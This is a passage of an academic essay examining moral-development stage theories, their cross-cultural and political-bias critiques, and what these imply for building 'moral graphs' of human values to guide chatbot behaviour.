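According to Murray, in *A Response to an Examination of the STAGES Scoring System*, most researchers in Loevinger's tradition expect scorers to agree 85 percent of the time. How impressive that is depends on how often they would agree by luck. If two scorers each put 80 percent of people at one stage and 20 percent at another, without reading a word, they would agree about 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

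kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For these two scorers, 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.17 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.53, which is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If they had used five stages equally often, chance agreement would be 20 percent, and the same 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.81. So the usual standard is easier to meet when most adults fall into one or two stages.

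Murray treats comparing two scoring systems as a separate task from checking that people apply one system consistently, and he prefers kappa for the comparison. Even if two scorers agreed perfectly about everyone's stage on Loevinger's test, we wouldn't know whether her later stages are the same as Kegan's fourth and fifth orders.

### Commons's rule for a higher order

Michael Commons, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, classifies tasks instead of people. His Model of Hierarchical Complexity has sixteen orders, numbered from 0 to 15. Commons, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Model of Hierarchical Complexity Produce Significant Gaps between Orders*, give three conditions that an action must meet to be one order higher than others:

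1. People have to define it in terms of actions at the order below.
2. It organises two or more of those actions.
3. It organises them in a non-arbitrary way, so that it matters how they fit together.

Adding and multiplying are both at order 7, because multiplication only repeats addition. Working out 3 × (4 + 5) belongs to order 8, because it coordinates the two skills. You have to add first and then multiply, which gives 27. If you multiply 3 by 4 and then add 5, you get 17. You can add the items on a shopping bill in any sequence, so adding up a long bill is at the same order as adding up a short one.

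If h(a) is the order of action a, and someone combines a with b, then:

- where the sequence makes no difference, the order of the combination is the higher of h(a) and h(b)
- where the sequence matters and h(a) = h(b), the order of the combination is h(a) + 1

The two actions must start at the same order. Combining an action at order 8 with one at order 5 doesn't produce order 9.

Someone can apply this rule to a task without watching anybody attempt it, and then check whether people find higher-order tasks harder. Commons and colleagues report that they do. In an earlier study, people solved problems about algebra, infinity, a balance beam and laundry. A problem's order predicted performance almost perfectly (coefficients of 0.92 to 0.98), and the number of calculations added very little to the prediction. In the 2014 study, the hardest tasks at one order were still easier than the easiest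 at the next.

These results support the model as a measure of difficulty, at least for problems like these. Commons defines a person's stage on a set of tasks as the highest order she completes successfully. A teacher can check answers in algebra, but for a task such as deciding how honest to be with a friend, somebody must first decide what counts as success, which Commons's definition doesn't specify.

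### Does growing mean getting better?

On Vividness, Chapman calls the fourth order "superior" to the third because people at the fourth can do everything that people at the third can, but not vice versa. At the fourth order, Ruth still understands how much a refusal would hurt Leo, but she can also decide what to do when agreeing would hurt someone else.

But Chapman also says that any coherent structure of principles counts as fourth-order, whatever the principles are. The superiority he describes is therefore one of ability, which people can use badly.

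Zachary Stein pursues this point in *Myth Busting and Metric Making* (2008). Then a doctoral student at Harvard, he discloses that he also worked for a company that sold developmental tests. He rejects what he calls "growth-to-goodness" models, in which higher is simply better. His shortest argument is that people can use medical knowledge to torture or to cure. A doctor who advises torturers has to coordinate how much pain a prisoner can bear with how long he can survive it. If she gets this wrong, he dies or says nothing. By Commons's rule, her task could be at a higher order than that of a nurse who holds the prisoner's hand afterwards. This would not show that the doctor is the better person, or even that she is reasoning well about what she ought to do.

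A defender of the ladder could answer that the doctor must have missed a stage. If later stages keep what the earlier ones taught, someone who has really grown will still care about the person in front of her. Chapman relies on a similar idea when he describes people between the fourth and fifth orders, who have seen through every system and may become nihilists. He thinks their nihilism rarely leads them to do harm, because they keep their earlier empathy and respect for others. *Kegan, Teach, Rao* puts quite different people at the same point, the "Sociopaths" of Venkatesh Rao's writing on office politics, who gain power by seeing through the rules that bind their colleagues. Neither writer offers any figures. If defenders of the ladder say that a cruel person can't have reached a high stage, they have made goodness part of the definition, and they can't use a test of complexity alone to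 identify who has reached it.

Stein proposes that psychologists measure what level a performance has reached and philosophers ask what it is worth. He says his company could measure the level of someone's reasoning about leadership long before it could tell whether the reasoning was any good. He also objects to scoring whole persons, because people do better with support and in familiar settings. He puts the difference at as much as three or four levels in one passage of his article and at a level or two in another. He would use the tests to decide what to teach someone next, but never whom to hire.

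Stein has also questioned the importance of stages themselves. In *Do Stages Belong at the Center of Developmental Theory?*, Dawson-Tunik, Fischer and Stein answer no, because stages describe how people develop and a theory should explain it. In *Integral Theory Making and the Need for Empirical Rigor* (2017), Susanne Cook-Greuter, who extended Loevinger's work, and two other prominent figures in the field, Wilber and Sharma, ask their colleagues for better-built models and proper testing. Someone could fully agree with that request and still believe that higher stages are better.

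Some enthusiasts have a personal reason to believe these theories. A commenter on *Kegan, Teach, Rao* observes that everyone who likes them places themselves at the highest level and the people they dislike below it. The commenter adds that our own minds naturally seem richer to us because we know them from the inside and other people's only from the outside.

The Institute of Applied Metatheory's *Beyond Alignment*, an internal working paper not written for peer review, applies to AI the idea that later stages are better. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and the paper objects that raters judge from their own "developmental altitude". It argues that adding more raters at similar altitudes would repeat the same distortion, and that averaging across altitudes would produce a position nobody holds. The point about adding similar raters is statistically fair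 and applies to any like-minded group. But the paper's remedy depends on being able to say that some positions take in more of morality than others. For this it relies on Kohlberg, Commons, Kegan and Loevinger, whose evidence is mostly about order and complexity, so a developer who followed its advice would still need an answer to Stein's question about worth.

### When a value balances two others

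Under definition 2.3, one value can be wiser than another because it adequately balances that other value with further values that matter. For example, when the woman asks a chatbot about her novel, a chatbot guided by respect might be blunt while she can still revise the book and gentle once it is published.

This value meets all three of Commons's conditions. Nobody could explain it without mentioning honesty and tact, and it organises both. The arrangement isn't arbitrary, because a chatbot that swapped when it used each would flatter her while criticism could still help and criticise her when it was too late to help. Being honest on weekdays and tactful at weekends would organise the two values but fail the third condition. Balancing values in this way is also a form of hierarchical integration, so this half of the definition shares a formal criterion with stage theories.

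The match is imperfect because Commons requires the two lower actions to be at the same order, and the definition does not. A value could balance a sophisticated idea of honesty with a childish idea of tact and be wiser than either, without being one order higher.

The word "adequately" makes a bigger difference. A swindler who knows when to use frankness and when to use flattery to win someone's trust can coordinate honesty and tact as skilfully as any good friend. Commons's rule doesn't distinguish the swindler from the friend. The definition does, but only because applying it requires a moral judgment about whether the swindler has given honesty the weight it deserves.

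### When a value clarifies another

The other half of the definition resembles Kegan's subject–object shift. For example, the narrator who discovered astronomy could finally ask what discipline had been for.

But either change can happen without the other. Ruth might notice that she has been making her decisions out of loyalty, think it over and decide to go on as before. Loyalty has become object, but she still needs to choose by it, so she hasn't found a wiser value. A man who has always known that he cares about punctuality, and can defend it, might realise that what he minds is wasting other people's time, and stop worrying about arriving early at an empty station. His new value clarifies the old one, which he had been aware of all along.

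The two changes also differ in scope. A person at Kegan's fourth order can examine all her relationships, including those with her parents, friends and employer, whereas the man at the station has learned only about trains and appointments.

### Sequence, summit and persons

Klingefjord and colleagues write of a person who "graduated" from one value to another, which makes moral learning sound like school. They also call this change a "locally-justified transition", which needs no universal rule to justify it. The second phrase fits their definition better. People do have to understand honesty and tact before they can see respect as a balance of the two, and that is a fixed sequence of a sort. But it has only two steps, people needn't ever have lived by either of the earlier values, and nobody can infer from it what comes next. Commons's model assigns every action an order, so he can compare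 any two actions, whereas Klingefjord and colleagues' definition gives no way to compare a value about novels with one about bedtimes.

It also has no highest value. That is a weaker defence than it seems, because a hierarchy doesn't need a top. *Beyond Alignment* also denies that there is a top, but still ranks some ways of reasoning above others.

The definition also doesn't rank people, but careful stage theorists don't either. Stein says that his company assesses "performances not people". *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development* uses an earlier version of Commons's model to rebuild Kohlberg's Stage 6, and concludes that at this stage morality belongs to the discussion between people and no longer to any one of them. This is similar to a moral graph, which no single participant wrote. The definition differs most clearly from these stage theories in having no common scale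 for values from different parts of life.

It also allows people to become wiser by moving to a simpler value. A man might have an elaborate scheme for deciding when to lie to his friends, based on how they feel, what they already know and how likely they are to find out. When a friend stops believing his compliments, he realises that he had wanted his friends to feel sure of him, and he starts telling them the truth. His new value organises less than the old one did, so Commons would probably put it at a lower order, but it counts as wiser because it clarifies what the scheme was for. Kegan might reply that the man hasn't gone back to a child's honesty, because he can explain what was wrong with the scheme. His reasons do differ from a child's, but a values card records only what a person attends to, so an honest child's card on this subject could read exactly like his.

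## The objection that the stages describe one culture's ideal

Kohlberg, Gilligan, Kegan and Loevinger all worked in the United States. They disagreed about a great deal, but all thought that people mature by relying less on what others expect and more on their own judgment. Critics have asked whether they discovered how human beings mature or only described the kind of adult educated Americans admire.

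In 1974, Elizabeth Simpson argued that Kohlberg had built his own culture's assumptions into the definitions of his stages. Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011), in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning*, observe that his sequence runs from the most relativistic view of morality to the most universalistic. If a society teaches that what you owe people depends on whether you are a son, a guest or a widow, its most thoughtful members may sound less advanced than a student from elsewhere who has learned to argue from universal principles.

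*Rationality, Culture, and the Construction of “Ethical Discourse”* (Edwards, 1985) sets out for sceptical anthropologists how Kohlberg and his colleagues answered this objection. Most anthropologists think that adults hand down a culture's morality to their children. Kohlberg and his colleagues accepted that this explains much of what people believe, but thought that the nature of human reasoning limits the kinds of argument anyone can give. On this view, people could hold any number of moral systems but defend them in only a few ways.

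### Duties that come with a role

In Kenya, Edwards used a dilemma written for the country about Daniel, a man who finished secondary school because his brother paid the fees. Daniel now has a wife, children and a job in the city. His brother has had an accident and can't work, so Daniel's parents tell him to pay for his brother's child to go to school. The child is the same age as Daniel's own son, and Daniel can't afford fees for both. His wife says their son must come first.

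Suppose a man answers that Daniel must pay for his nephew because Daniel is a son and a brother. Kohlberg described Stage 3 as living up to what people expect of a son, a brother or a friend, so a scorer could easily place the answer at that stage. But the man may have thought hard about what brothers owe each other and whether a debt for schooling can wait. Edwards thinks it reasonable to suppose that people in non-Western societies often understand such obligations with far more sophistication than Americans do. If so, Kohlberg's scale was least sensitive to the part of morality that people in those societies had worked out most fully.

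The psychologists Joan Miller and David Bersoff gave Americans and Indians dilemmas in which a person could meet an obligation to someone close to them only by committing an injustice. The Indians were more inclined to put the obligation first. If Kohlberg replied that the Americans were right, he would have to show that justice should come first in such conflicts, and he could not do so with a scale that already placed justice at the top.

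The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues questioned where to draw the line between morality and convention. They interviewed children and adults from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India, and from Christian and Jewish families in a university neighbourhood of Chicago. They asked about breaches of local norms, such as a widow eating fish, or an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father's death. People in Bhubaneswar saw these norms as part of a natural moral order, whereas an American psychologist would probably call them conventions. A researcher who classifies them as conventions before the interviews begin has already adopted the Chicago view.

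Kohlberg's son gave up meat at four because he thought it was bad to kill animals, a view that might have met less disagreement in India. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a study there in which the unity of life, connecting people with animals and plants, emerged as a moral principle that Kohlberg had not discussed. This principle covers more beings than his principle of respect for persons, so anyone who thinks moral judgments improve as they consider more of those affected should rate it rather highly.

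### Where the stages turned up

By 1985, when John Snarey reviewed the cross-cultural research, psychologists had used Kohlberg's interview in some 45 studies of moral development in 27 countries. Scorers could easily recognise Stages 1 and 2 in every cultural sample, and Edwards concludes that the first three or four stages capture something that isn't specific to any one culture.

The postconventional level appeared much less consistently across cultures. Sachdeva and colleagues report that Snarey found it in none of the eight traditional tribal or village societies in his review. He concluded that Kohlberg's model was culturally biased because Kohlberg had developed it largely with city dwellers.

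Postconventional answers are rare almost everywhere, so failing to find any in a single village proves little. If one adult in twenty reasons this way and a researcher interviews twelve people, the chance that none of them does so is about 54 percent (0.95 to the twelfth power). With twelve people in each of eight villages, the chance of finding nobody falls to about 0.7 percent. These sample sizes are invented, but they show why finding nobody in all eight villages is hard to attribute to chance.

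Villages differ from cities in more than culture. Edwards notes that the upper stages are also unevenly spread across social classes within Western countries, and two classes in one city may share a language, a religion and a government. The kinds of conflict people have to settle may matter more. Where strangers sue each other and parliaments rewrite laws, people get practice in asking what makes a law fair. In a village where everyone knows both parties to a quarrel, an appeal to their relationship may work better. Snarey made a similar point about prisons, where relying on personal relationships and immediate repayment makes more sense than relying on abstract ideals. A low score may therefore reflect a person's surroundings more than how well he could reason elsewhere.

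John Gibbs, a close colleague of Kohlberg's, proposed a revision that meets much of this objection. In the late 1970s, he argued that only the first four stages are true developmental stages, and he called Stages 1 and 2 immature and Stages 3 and 4 mature. He regarded Stages 5 and 6 as reflections about morality, which depend more on education and cultural background than on growing up. In 2007, he and his colleagues re-examined Kohlberg's claims of universality using more recent research, and again found support for the lower stages across many cultures. By 1983, Kohlberg had also accepted that moral development stops following strict stages at some point, though he placed that point later than Gibbs did.

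In Gibbs's version, a villager who reasons at Stage 3 or 4 counts as a mature adult. Without the highest stages, Kohlberg could still say that an adult reasons better than a child who thinks only of punishment, which few people in any culture would dispute. But he could no longer use the sequence to rank an American lawyer above a Kenyan elder.

### Can one interview travel?

Critics also objected to the interview. Shweder argued in 1982 that it rewards people who can put their reasoning into words, although much of what people know about right and wrong shows only in how they act. A woman might treat her neighbours with great tact for fifty years but struggle to explain her reasoning about the Heinz dilemma.

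Edwards agrees that such unspoken knowledge matters, but her fieldwork convinced her that reasoning aloud is neither a Western habit nor a product of schooling. Kenyans of all ages and walks of life enjoyed discussing the dilemmas. When asked about Daniel's school fees, they would say it was a very hard question and ask for a minute to think.

Researchers have also written dilemmas to suit the local culture. In Taiwan, Benjamin Lee asked whether a good son should testify against his father, a spy for the communists. In Papua New Guinea, Ann Tietjen and Lawrence Walker used a real event. Village elders had banned fishing after a death, as custom required, but food was short, and a man had to decide whether to break the ban to feed his hungry family. Researchers can therefore replace the story of Heinz and the druggist, to which critics could fairly object, without giving up Kohlberg's method.

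The scoring manual is harder to replace. Edwards describes how Snarey reexamined answers that earlier researchers had found difficult to score. He set aside the incomplete ones and studied the rest, which didn't fit the manual. These usually fell between Stages 3 and 4 or between Stages 4 and 5. People gave reasons that sounded like one stage but seemed to look at society from the perspective of the next.

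Some of these answers came from an Israeli kibbutz, a community whose members live and work collectively. Researchers first guessed that several members' communal arguments belonged at Stage 4, but placed them at Stage 5 once they understood them better. Kohlberg was one of these researchers, so he accepted that the manual could underrate people who did not talk like Americans.

Edwards hopes that anthropologists will help to correct the manual. She says Kohlberg's group derived all its definitions from people's answers, so new answers can change them. That is too generous, since Kohlberg said he had started from what Western philosophers meant by morality. The kibbutz members also gave no new answers between their first score and their second, higher one. Their score rose because researchers had learned to understand them. That is welcome, but a community that nobody has studied as patiently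 will keep its lower score.

Other results are harder to interpret. In Ladakh, a Tibetan region of northern India, Buddhist monks scored lower than laypeople. The researchers concluded that Kohlberg's model could not deal properly with principles of cooperation and nonviolence. They may be right, but the monks may also have had less practice than laypeople with questions about property and contracts. In Taiwan, another team found that participants' scores could change depending on whether they reasoned as a son or as a father. Sachdeva and colleagues say that Kohlberg's theory has no place for judgments that depend on a person's role. A scorer would consider such a participant inconsistent, but the participant might reply that it would be strange for a father and a son to see their duties in exactly the same way.

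### Whom a village asks for advice

Two of the studies that Edwards describes bear on the word "wiser" because the researchers began with people whose judgment the community already trusted. In Kokwet, a Kipsigis village in western Kenya, researchers interviewed six men reputed to be the "most honest", whom neighbours often asked to help settle disputes, and compared them with six other men of similar wealth, religion and education. In Papua New Guinea, Tietjen and Walker compared traditional, government and religious leaders with men who held no such position. In both places, the trusted men used more Stage 3 reasoning and the others more Stage 2.

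This is the best evidence in the cross-cultural research that a ranking by stage can match what local people admire. Schooling doesn't explain the result in Kokwet. In Edwards's data, the leaders had slightly less schooling than the other men (an average of 2.3 years against 3.2), although they were nearly seven years older. But the sample was tiny and included no women. The leaders also gave longer answers, and their higher scores may partly reflect the practice they get at explaining themselves when they settle disputes.

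Their answers to one question show how stage and reputation agreed. A father had promised his son that he could buy a record player with money the boy had earned, but then wanted the money to repair his own radio. Asked whether it was bad of the father to break his promise, the leaders talked about what he might have been trying to do, how the boy would take it and what would happen between them. Most of the other men said briefly that it was bad, because he had promised.

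The leaders disagreed. The oldest, who was 75, thought it wasn't bad for a father to ask for the money, because he is finding out whether his son's heart is straight. He described this as trying to "mix your blood with that of your child", and added that the boy should be allowed to keep his earnings next time. The youngest, who was 32, said that a boy who has never wasted money and knows his father already has some will not want to hand it over. He concluded that the father had no right to make such an unfair demand.

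People in Kokwet seem to have trusted men who considered more of what was at stake, and Kohlberg, Taylor and Chang could all recognise that as a merit. But the old man's values card might be about testing a son's loyalty, and the young man's about letting him keep what he has earned. People who agreed that both men were wise could still disagree about which card was wiser. So even if voters in Kenya and the United States shared an idea of what makes someone wise, they might not draw the same arrows.

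### Cultures argue with themselves

Walker, who had reviewed the evidence on sex differences, also examined culture. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, concluded that the criteria for a strict stage model hold universally. Their conclusion leaves open whether Kohlberg had chosen the right endpoint.

Wainryb, in *Moral Development in Culture*, disputes an assumption that many of Kohlberg's critics share. Psychologists have often described the United States and Western Europe as individualistic, with a morality of rights, and much of Asia, Africa and South America as collectivistic, with a morality of duties. Wainryb, who builds on the work of the psychologist Elliot Turiel, objects that these labels reduce people to copies of their culture, when in fact people argue about their customs, resent some of them and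 try to change others. She cites a large 2002 review in which the differences between the two kinds of society were neither large nor systematic.

Several of the Kenyans who discussed Daniel's problem answered with proverbs about looking after your own first, which would have surprised anyone who relied on the labels. In a Kipsigis version, if sparks from the fire land on you while you are holding a baby, you brush them off yourself before you help the baby. Flight attendants give parents much the same advice about oxygen masks, though an American might hear the proverb as selfish.

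Wainryb also describes research finding that four- and five-year-olds in North America negotiate with their parents over what they regard as their own business, yet children there also care about authority and obedience, which psychologists often associate with collectivistic societies. Science News' *Morality Play* reports similar conclusions from the psychologist Charles Helwig, who finds it remarkable "how little cultural variation" there is in how children's moral reasoning develops. He thinks children work out this reasoning from family relationships that are much the same everywhere, for instance by judging whether their parents' punishments are fair, rather than assuming they are born with it.

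Wainryb's evidence supports the universality of some moral concerns much better than it supports Kohlberg's order of stages. Wainryb reports that American and Canadian children as young as six or seven treat freedom of speech and religion as rights that people have everywhere, even where the law denies them. In Kohlberg's theory, judging laws by rights marks the postconventional level, which most adults never reach. A child's idea of a right is no doubt simpler than a philosopher's, but if six-year-olds already have one, the stages place respect for rights too late in development.

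Turiel's group may also have underestimated what adults contribute. They argued that children discover for themselves that it is wrong to hurt people or treat them unfairly, and distinguish this from breaking a rule of etiquette. Edwards reexamined records of Luo children in Kenya, aged two to twelve, talking to each other and to their parents. She found that both adults and children treated as moral some kinds of rules that Americans consider merely conventional.

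Wainryb points out that people who appeal for tolerance usually assume that everyone in a culture agrees, and so overlook some of the people they mean to help. "In Bhubaneswar, a widow should not eat fish" may be an accurate report of what most people there think, but not every widow shares that view. An outsider who defers to the custom out of respect is favoring the views of some local people over those of others.

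Still, countries can differ even when people within each country disagree. If 70 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another put a duty to relatives first, many people in both countries dissent, but a majority vote would have opposite results in the two. This matters for the moral graph because its arrows come from majorities.

### What applies to the moral graph

A culture's ideal could influence the results at several points, and at some of them the moral graph is better protected than Kohlberg's research was.

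| | Kohlberg's original research | The trial of the moral graph |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Boys in Chicago | 500 Americans |
| What they discussed | Dilemmas chosen by Kohlberg | Three questions to a chatbot, chosen by the researchers |
| How their answers were sorted | By stage, following a manual | By a chatbot, which turned them into values cards |
| What came out on top | Principles of justice, which Kohlberg had placed there | Whatever the votes favoured |

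The objection to the sample applies in full. Klingefjord and colleagues studied only Americans because of the cost, and they name Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates as places where they do not know how well their process would work. The limitation does no harm if Americans are deciding how a chatbot should talk to Americans, but it becomes serious if a company trains a chatbot on the study's graph and offers it in Lagos. By the researchers' own standard of legitimacy, the people a model affects should recognise and endorse the values behind it. They add that they did not ask whether people felt an appropriate group had been consulted.

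Their questions were also American, most obviously the one about January 6th, but researchers can change them as easily as Lee and Tietjen changed Kohlberg's dilemmas. Someone in Nairobi could ask a chatbot about school fees in almost the same words as Daniel.

The graph has no scoring manual, but the interview shapes what people say. When a participant offers a rule, the chatbot may ask what good thing the rule is meant to make possible. That question suits a rule about bedtimes better than it suits the eldest son in Bhubaneswar, who may not think that going without a haircut after his father's death is *for* anything. To take part, he would have to describe the duty as a means of attending to something else, or explain that keeping it is itself part of living well. The format allows the second answer, but the interviewer would need to recognise it.

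The published interview with the woman who had called abortion murder shows how much this can matter. The chatbot wrote her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She liked it for Christian users, but said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that it respected each person's beliefs and asked again, and she refused again. It then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The card in the transcript omits that condition and recommends respect for whatever religion a person has, although she had claimed that one religion was true.

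Many people will prefer the card to her opinion, and a company with customers of every religion would have good reason to. But if she had been one of Kohlberg's subjects, critics would have said the researchers translated her answer into their own moral language. The same complaint is fair here, even without stages. The language model's cultural leanings could add to the problem.

Klingefjord and colleagues also used a language model to rate people's first answers for how ideological they were. One sign of ideology was "strong normative judgments about the lives of others". By that test, much of what people in Bhubaneswar believe about widows would count as ideology, so the rating would be a poor measure to use in India. It did not distort the ranking, however, because it did not decide which values entered the graph.

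### When a majority supplies the ideal

The best defence of the graph is that it has no fixed endpoint. If participants in another country judged deference to parents wiser than independence, their graph would show it.

But voters can supply an ideal without an expert's help. In the part of the American graph on religion, the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under this value, ChatGPT would consider a person's relationship with their faith and the importance of their personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues cite this as evidence that winning values are less ideological than the slogans people start with. The value is gentler than telling a frightened girl that she is about to commit murder. Yet the idea that faith is above all a matter for the individual conscience is itself a religious view, which some traditions embrace and others reject. A community that expects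 a girl to take such a question to her family or her priest might see the winning value as a loss of wisdom.

Adding voters from other countries would help, but the result would then depend on how many came from each. Suppose people vote on which value is wiser in Daniel's problem: providing for one's own children or repaying the relatives who helped one. In one country, 70 percent choose providing for one's children. In another, only 20 percent do. With 400 voters from the first country and 100 from the second, providing for one's children wins by 300 votes to 200. With 250 from each, repaying relatives wins by 275 to 225, and the arrow points the other way, even though opinion within each country is unchanged.

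A separate graph for each country would avoid this, and Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate, personalised models for conflicts that no value can resolve. But Wainryb's objection would also apply to national graphs. In the second country, one voter in five disagreed with the majority, and Daniel's wife probably would too. A chatbot that told her what her culture considers wise would be siding with her parents-in-law.

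Contexts offer a more promising solution. Klingefjord and colleagues think that many apparent conflicts over values arise because people live in different circumstances. Their published example of a context, "When advising someone in distress", is too general to reveal such differences. An American who puts his own son first may be imagining a man who paid for his own education. If the context specified that a brother had paid for it and could no longer work, some Americans might well side with the brother. Some Kenyans might side with the son if the context specified that the state paid for schooling. Researchers could put the same detailed context to voters in both countries and publish the votes separately. Any remaining disagreement would be much better evidence of a difference in values, and the researchers could then ask voters on each side for their reasons.

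## Do people recognise better reasons or a political voice?

Voters who disagree about Daniel's school fees could explain their reasons at length, but a moral graph uses only their votes. A vote that someone "became wiser" is useful if voters can tell a better value from one that merely sounds better. A father might stop nagging his ten-year-old about homework because he has found out that the boy can't follow fractions and is too embarrassed to say so. Or he might stop because he has learned to "honour his son's unfolding journey". In the second case he has mostly changed his vocabulary, but a voter who likes the new vocabulary might still call him wiser.

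Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s by asking people to judge other people's moral reasons instead of giving their own.

### Preferring an argument without understanding it

Rest, Turiel and Kohlberg published an early experiment of this kind in 1969, and Rest published another in 1973. *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) reports that people in several such experiments preferred arguments above their own stage, as Rest found adolescents did. But they could accurately paraphrase only arguments no more than one stage above their own.

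Someone at Stage 3 might therefore prefer a Stage 5 argument she couldn't explain, perhaps because she sensed it was better before she could say why. Rest and colleagues cite a study in which people could tell which of two problems had a solution without knowing the solution.

In one experiment, researchers showed people irregular polygons so briefly that nobody could recognise them afterwards. People still liked those polygons better than new ones, and couldn't explain why. A preference can therefore come from familiarity alone. A student who has heard many speeches about rights might like an argument about rights for the same reason.

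In 1984, Walker and two colleagues tested whether people preferred higher-stage statements simply because the language was more complicated. They used statements from five stages, since earlier experiments hadn't covered every stage, and had people compare them in pairs. People still valued the higher-stage statements more after the team allowed for the difficulty of the language. The preference might still be explained by how familiar the ideas were.

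### Sorting reasons from simplistic to wise

Boom and colleagues came closer to asking people to vote on what is wiser. They gave participants nine reasons for the same decision and asked them to sort the reasons from simplistic to wise, whether or not they agreed with the decision. The researchers avoided asking which reason was the most moral because the Dutch word *moreel* makes students think of old-fashioned precepts.

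Each participant sorted three sets of reasons. One set was against Heinz stealing the drug, one was for it, and one concerned a promise. The researchers adapted the reasons from Kohlberg's scoring manual, and each set had one for each stage from 1 to 5 and one for each step in between. They kept the reasons in each set to roughly the same length, and the more advanced reasons did not have significantly more complex sentences.

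They then correlated each person's order with Kohlberg's. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Group | People | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order |
|---|---|---|
| Russian pupils aged about 14 | 103 | 0.34 |
| Russian pupils aged about 16 | 93 | 0.42 |
| Dutch university students, 1999 | 278 | 0.53 |
| Dutch university students, 1998 | 275 | 0.59 |

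This result supports Kohlberg, because the participants didn't have his manual and no other order described their answers better overall. Rest had tried a ranking test with 47 people in 1973 and got no clear result, which Boom and colleagues attributed to the small sample.

However, the agreement was mostly about the lower stages. The Dutch students ranked reasons clearly up to Stage 4 but didn't reliably put Stage 5 above it. The younger Russians managed only about the first three stages. The averages hide this, because the correlation depends on how far each reason is from its place in Kohlberg's order. With nine reasons, the formula is:

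correlation = 1 − (sum of the squared differences in rank) ÷ 120

Someone who put the five lowest reasons in Kohlberg's order but reversed the top four would misplace those four by 3, 1, 1 and 3 places. The squares of these errors add up to 20, so the correlation would still be 0.83. People can therefore score well by recognising the worst reasons, even if they completely disagree with Kohlberg about the order of the best ones.

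Boom and colleagues had expected something like this. They think people can criticise ways of thinking they have outgrown, but can't consistently rank those they have yet to reach. As evidence, they divided most participants into three groups by their scores on a separate multiple-choice test of moral judgment. The average correlation rose from 0.33 in the lowest group to 0.62 in the highest. This fits their theory, but both tasks included the Heinz story and asked people to recognise reasons rather than produce them. Anyone who can recognise how thoughtful people talk would probably do well on both.

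The content of the reasons may also have helped students rank them. In the set about the promise, the three lowest reasons all concerned reward or punishment, while the highest concerned human dignity and autonomy. A student who knows that children worry about punishment could rank those reasons low without comparing the arguments. Boom and colleagues looked for effects of this sort and found no systematic one, but among the younger Russians, one Stage 3 reason departed sharply from the pattern. It was the only reason in the task that appealed to authority and important people.

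Scores on the DIT, Rest's questionnaire, may also reflect verbal ability. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, found that adolescents in the top 0.5 percent for intellectual ability scored higher than college freshmen four or five years older. This fits Kohlberg's view that people need a certain level of intelligence to understand the higher arguments, but the same result would appear if scores depended mainly on how well people read.

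Larger samples can't settle whether people recognise better reasons or a political voice. *Stages of moral judgment development* fitted a statistical model to 55,319 completed questionnaires and found that the order of the stages in the answers matched the theory well. Hofmann and colleagues found no such order among 234 people, but that is much weaker evidence. If the questionnaire sorts people by verbal ability or politics, though, a sample of 55,319 would still show the order very clearly.

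### Answering as a radical

In *The relationship between moral reasoning and political orientation* (1983), Emler, Renwick and Malone argued that adults' stage scores reflect their politics, because "moral reasoning and political attitudes are by and large one and the same thing". On their view, conventional answers express a conservative outlook and postconventional answers express a radical one, and adults who give one kind of answer are no more developed than those who give the other.

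In one study, left-wing, moderate and right-wing students took the Defining Issues Test twice, answering first as themselves and then as they thought either a conservative or a radical would. When right-wing and moderate students answered as a radical, their scores for postconventional reasoning rose.

Right-wing students scored higher when told to answer as a radical, which is harder to explain than a fall would have been, because anyone can do badly on purpose. If they had scored low as themselves because they lacked the postconventional schema, the instruction shouldn't have helped. They could evidently pick out the postconventional items, so they had rated them low for some other reason, and the obvious one is that they disagreed with them.

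A defender of the DIT could say that the student imitating a radical picked out the high-scoring items by their vocabulary. He knows that radicals talk about rights and society, so he chose items that mentioned them, without following the arguments. His first score would then still show how far he had developed, and only the second would be an imitation. This may well be what happened. But the same explanation casts doubt on a left-wing student's high score, because she could also have earned it by choosing the phrases her friends use.

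The defender might instead allow that the right-wing student understood the arguments and preferred his own. In that case his questionnaire score records his judgment. He may have judged badly, but somebody would have to show him why, and they couldn't do that by pointing to his score.

Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, ran a similar test in a different political culture. Seventy-five young adults, all politically active students or graduates, answered a measure of moral reasoning from their own perspective and from a contrasting one. Markoulis interpreted the results as supporting Emler, but noted that people may be able to tell moral arguments apart without understanding them, and that the instructions may have affected the answers. People active in politics also often hear their opponents' arguments, so they may be unusually good at imitating them.

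The dispute then spread to accounting, where researchers often use the DIT to study professional ethics. *Morality vs. ideology* (2002) reports an experiment that compared separate groups of people and found further support for political bias in the questionnaire. Using separate groups is an improvement, because people who take a test twice can see what the experimenter has changed and may exaggerate the difference. *The Influence of Political Ideology on DIT Scores* re-examines the work of Fisher and Sweeney, who had also found political bias when students placed themselves on a seven-point political scale. The later study used a nine-point scale with 115 students, and suggests that the choice of scale may explain the earlier finding. Evidence that depends on two extra points on a scale is rather fragile, but this objection doesn't affect Emler's students, whose scores rose when they changed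 roles.

### Two churches in Minnesota

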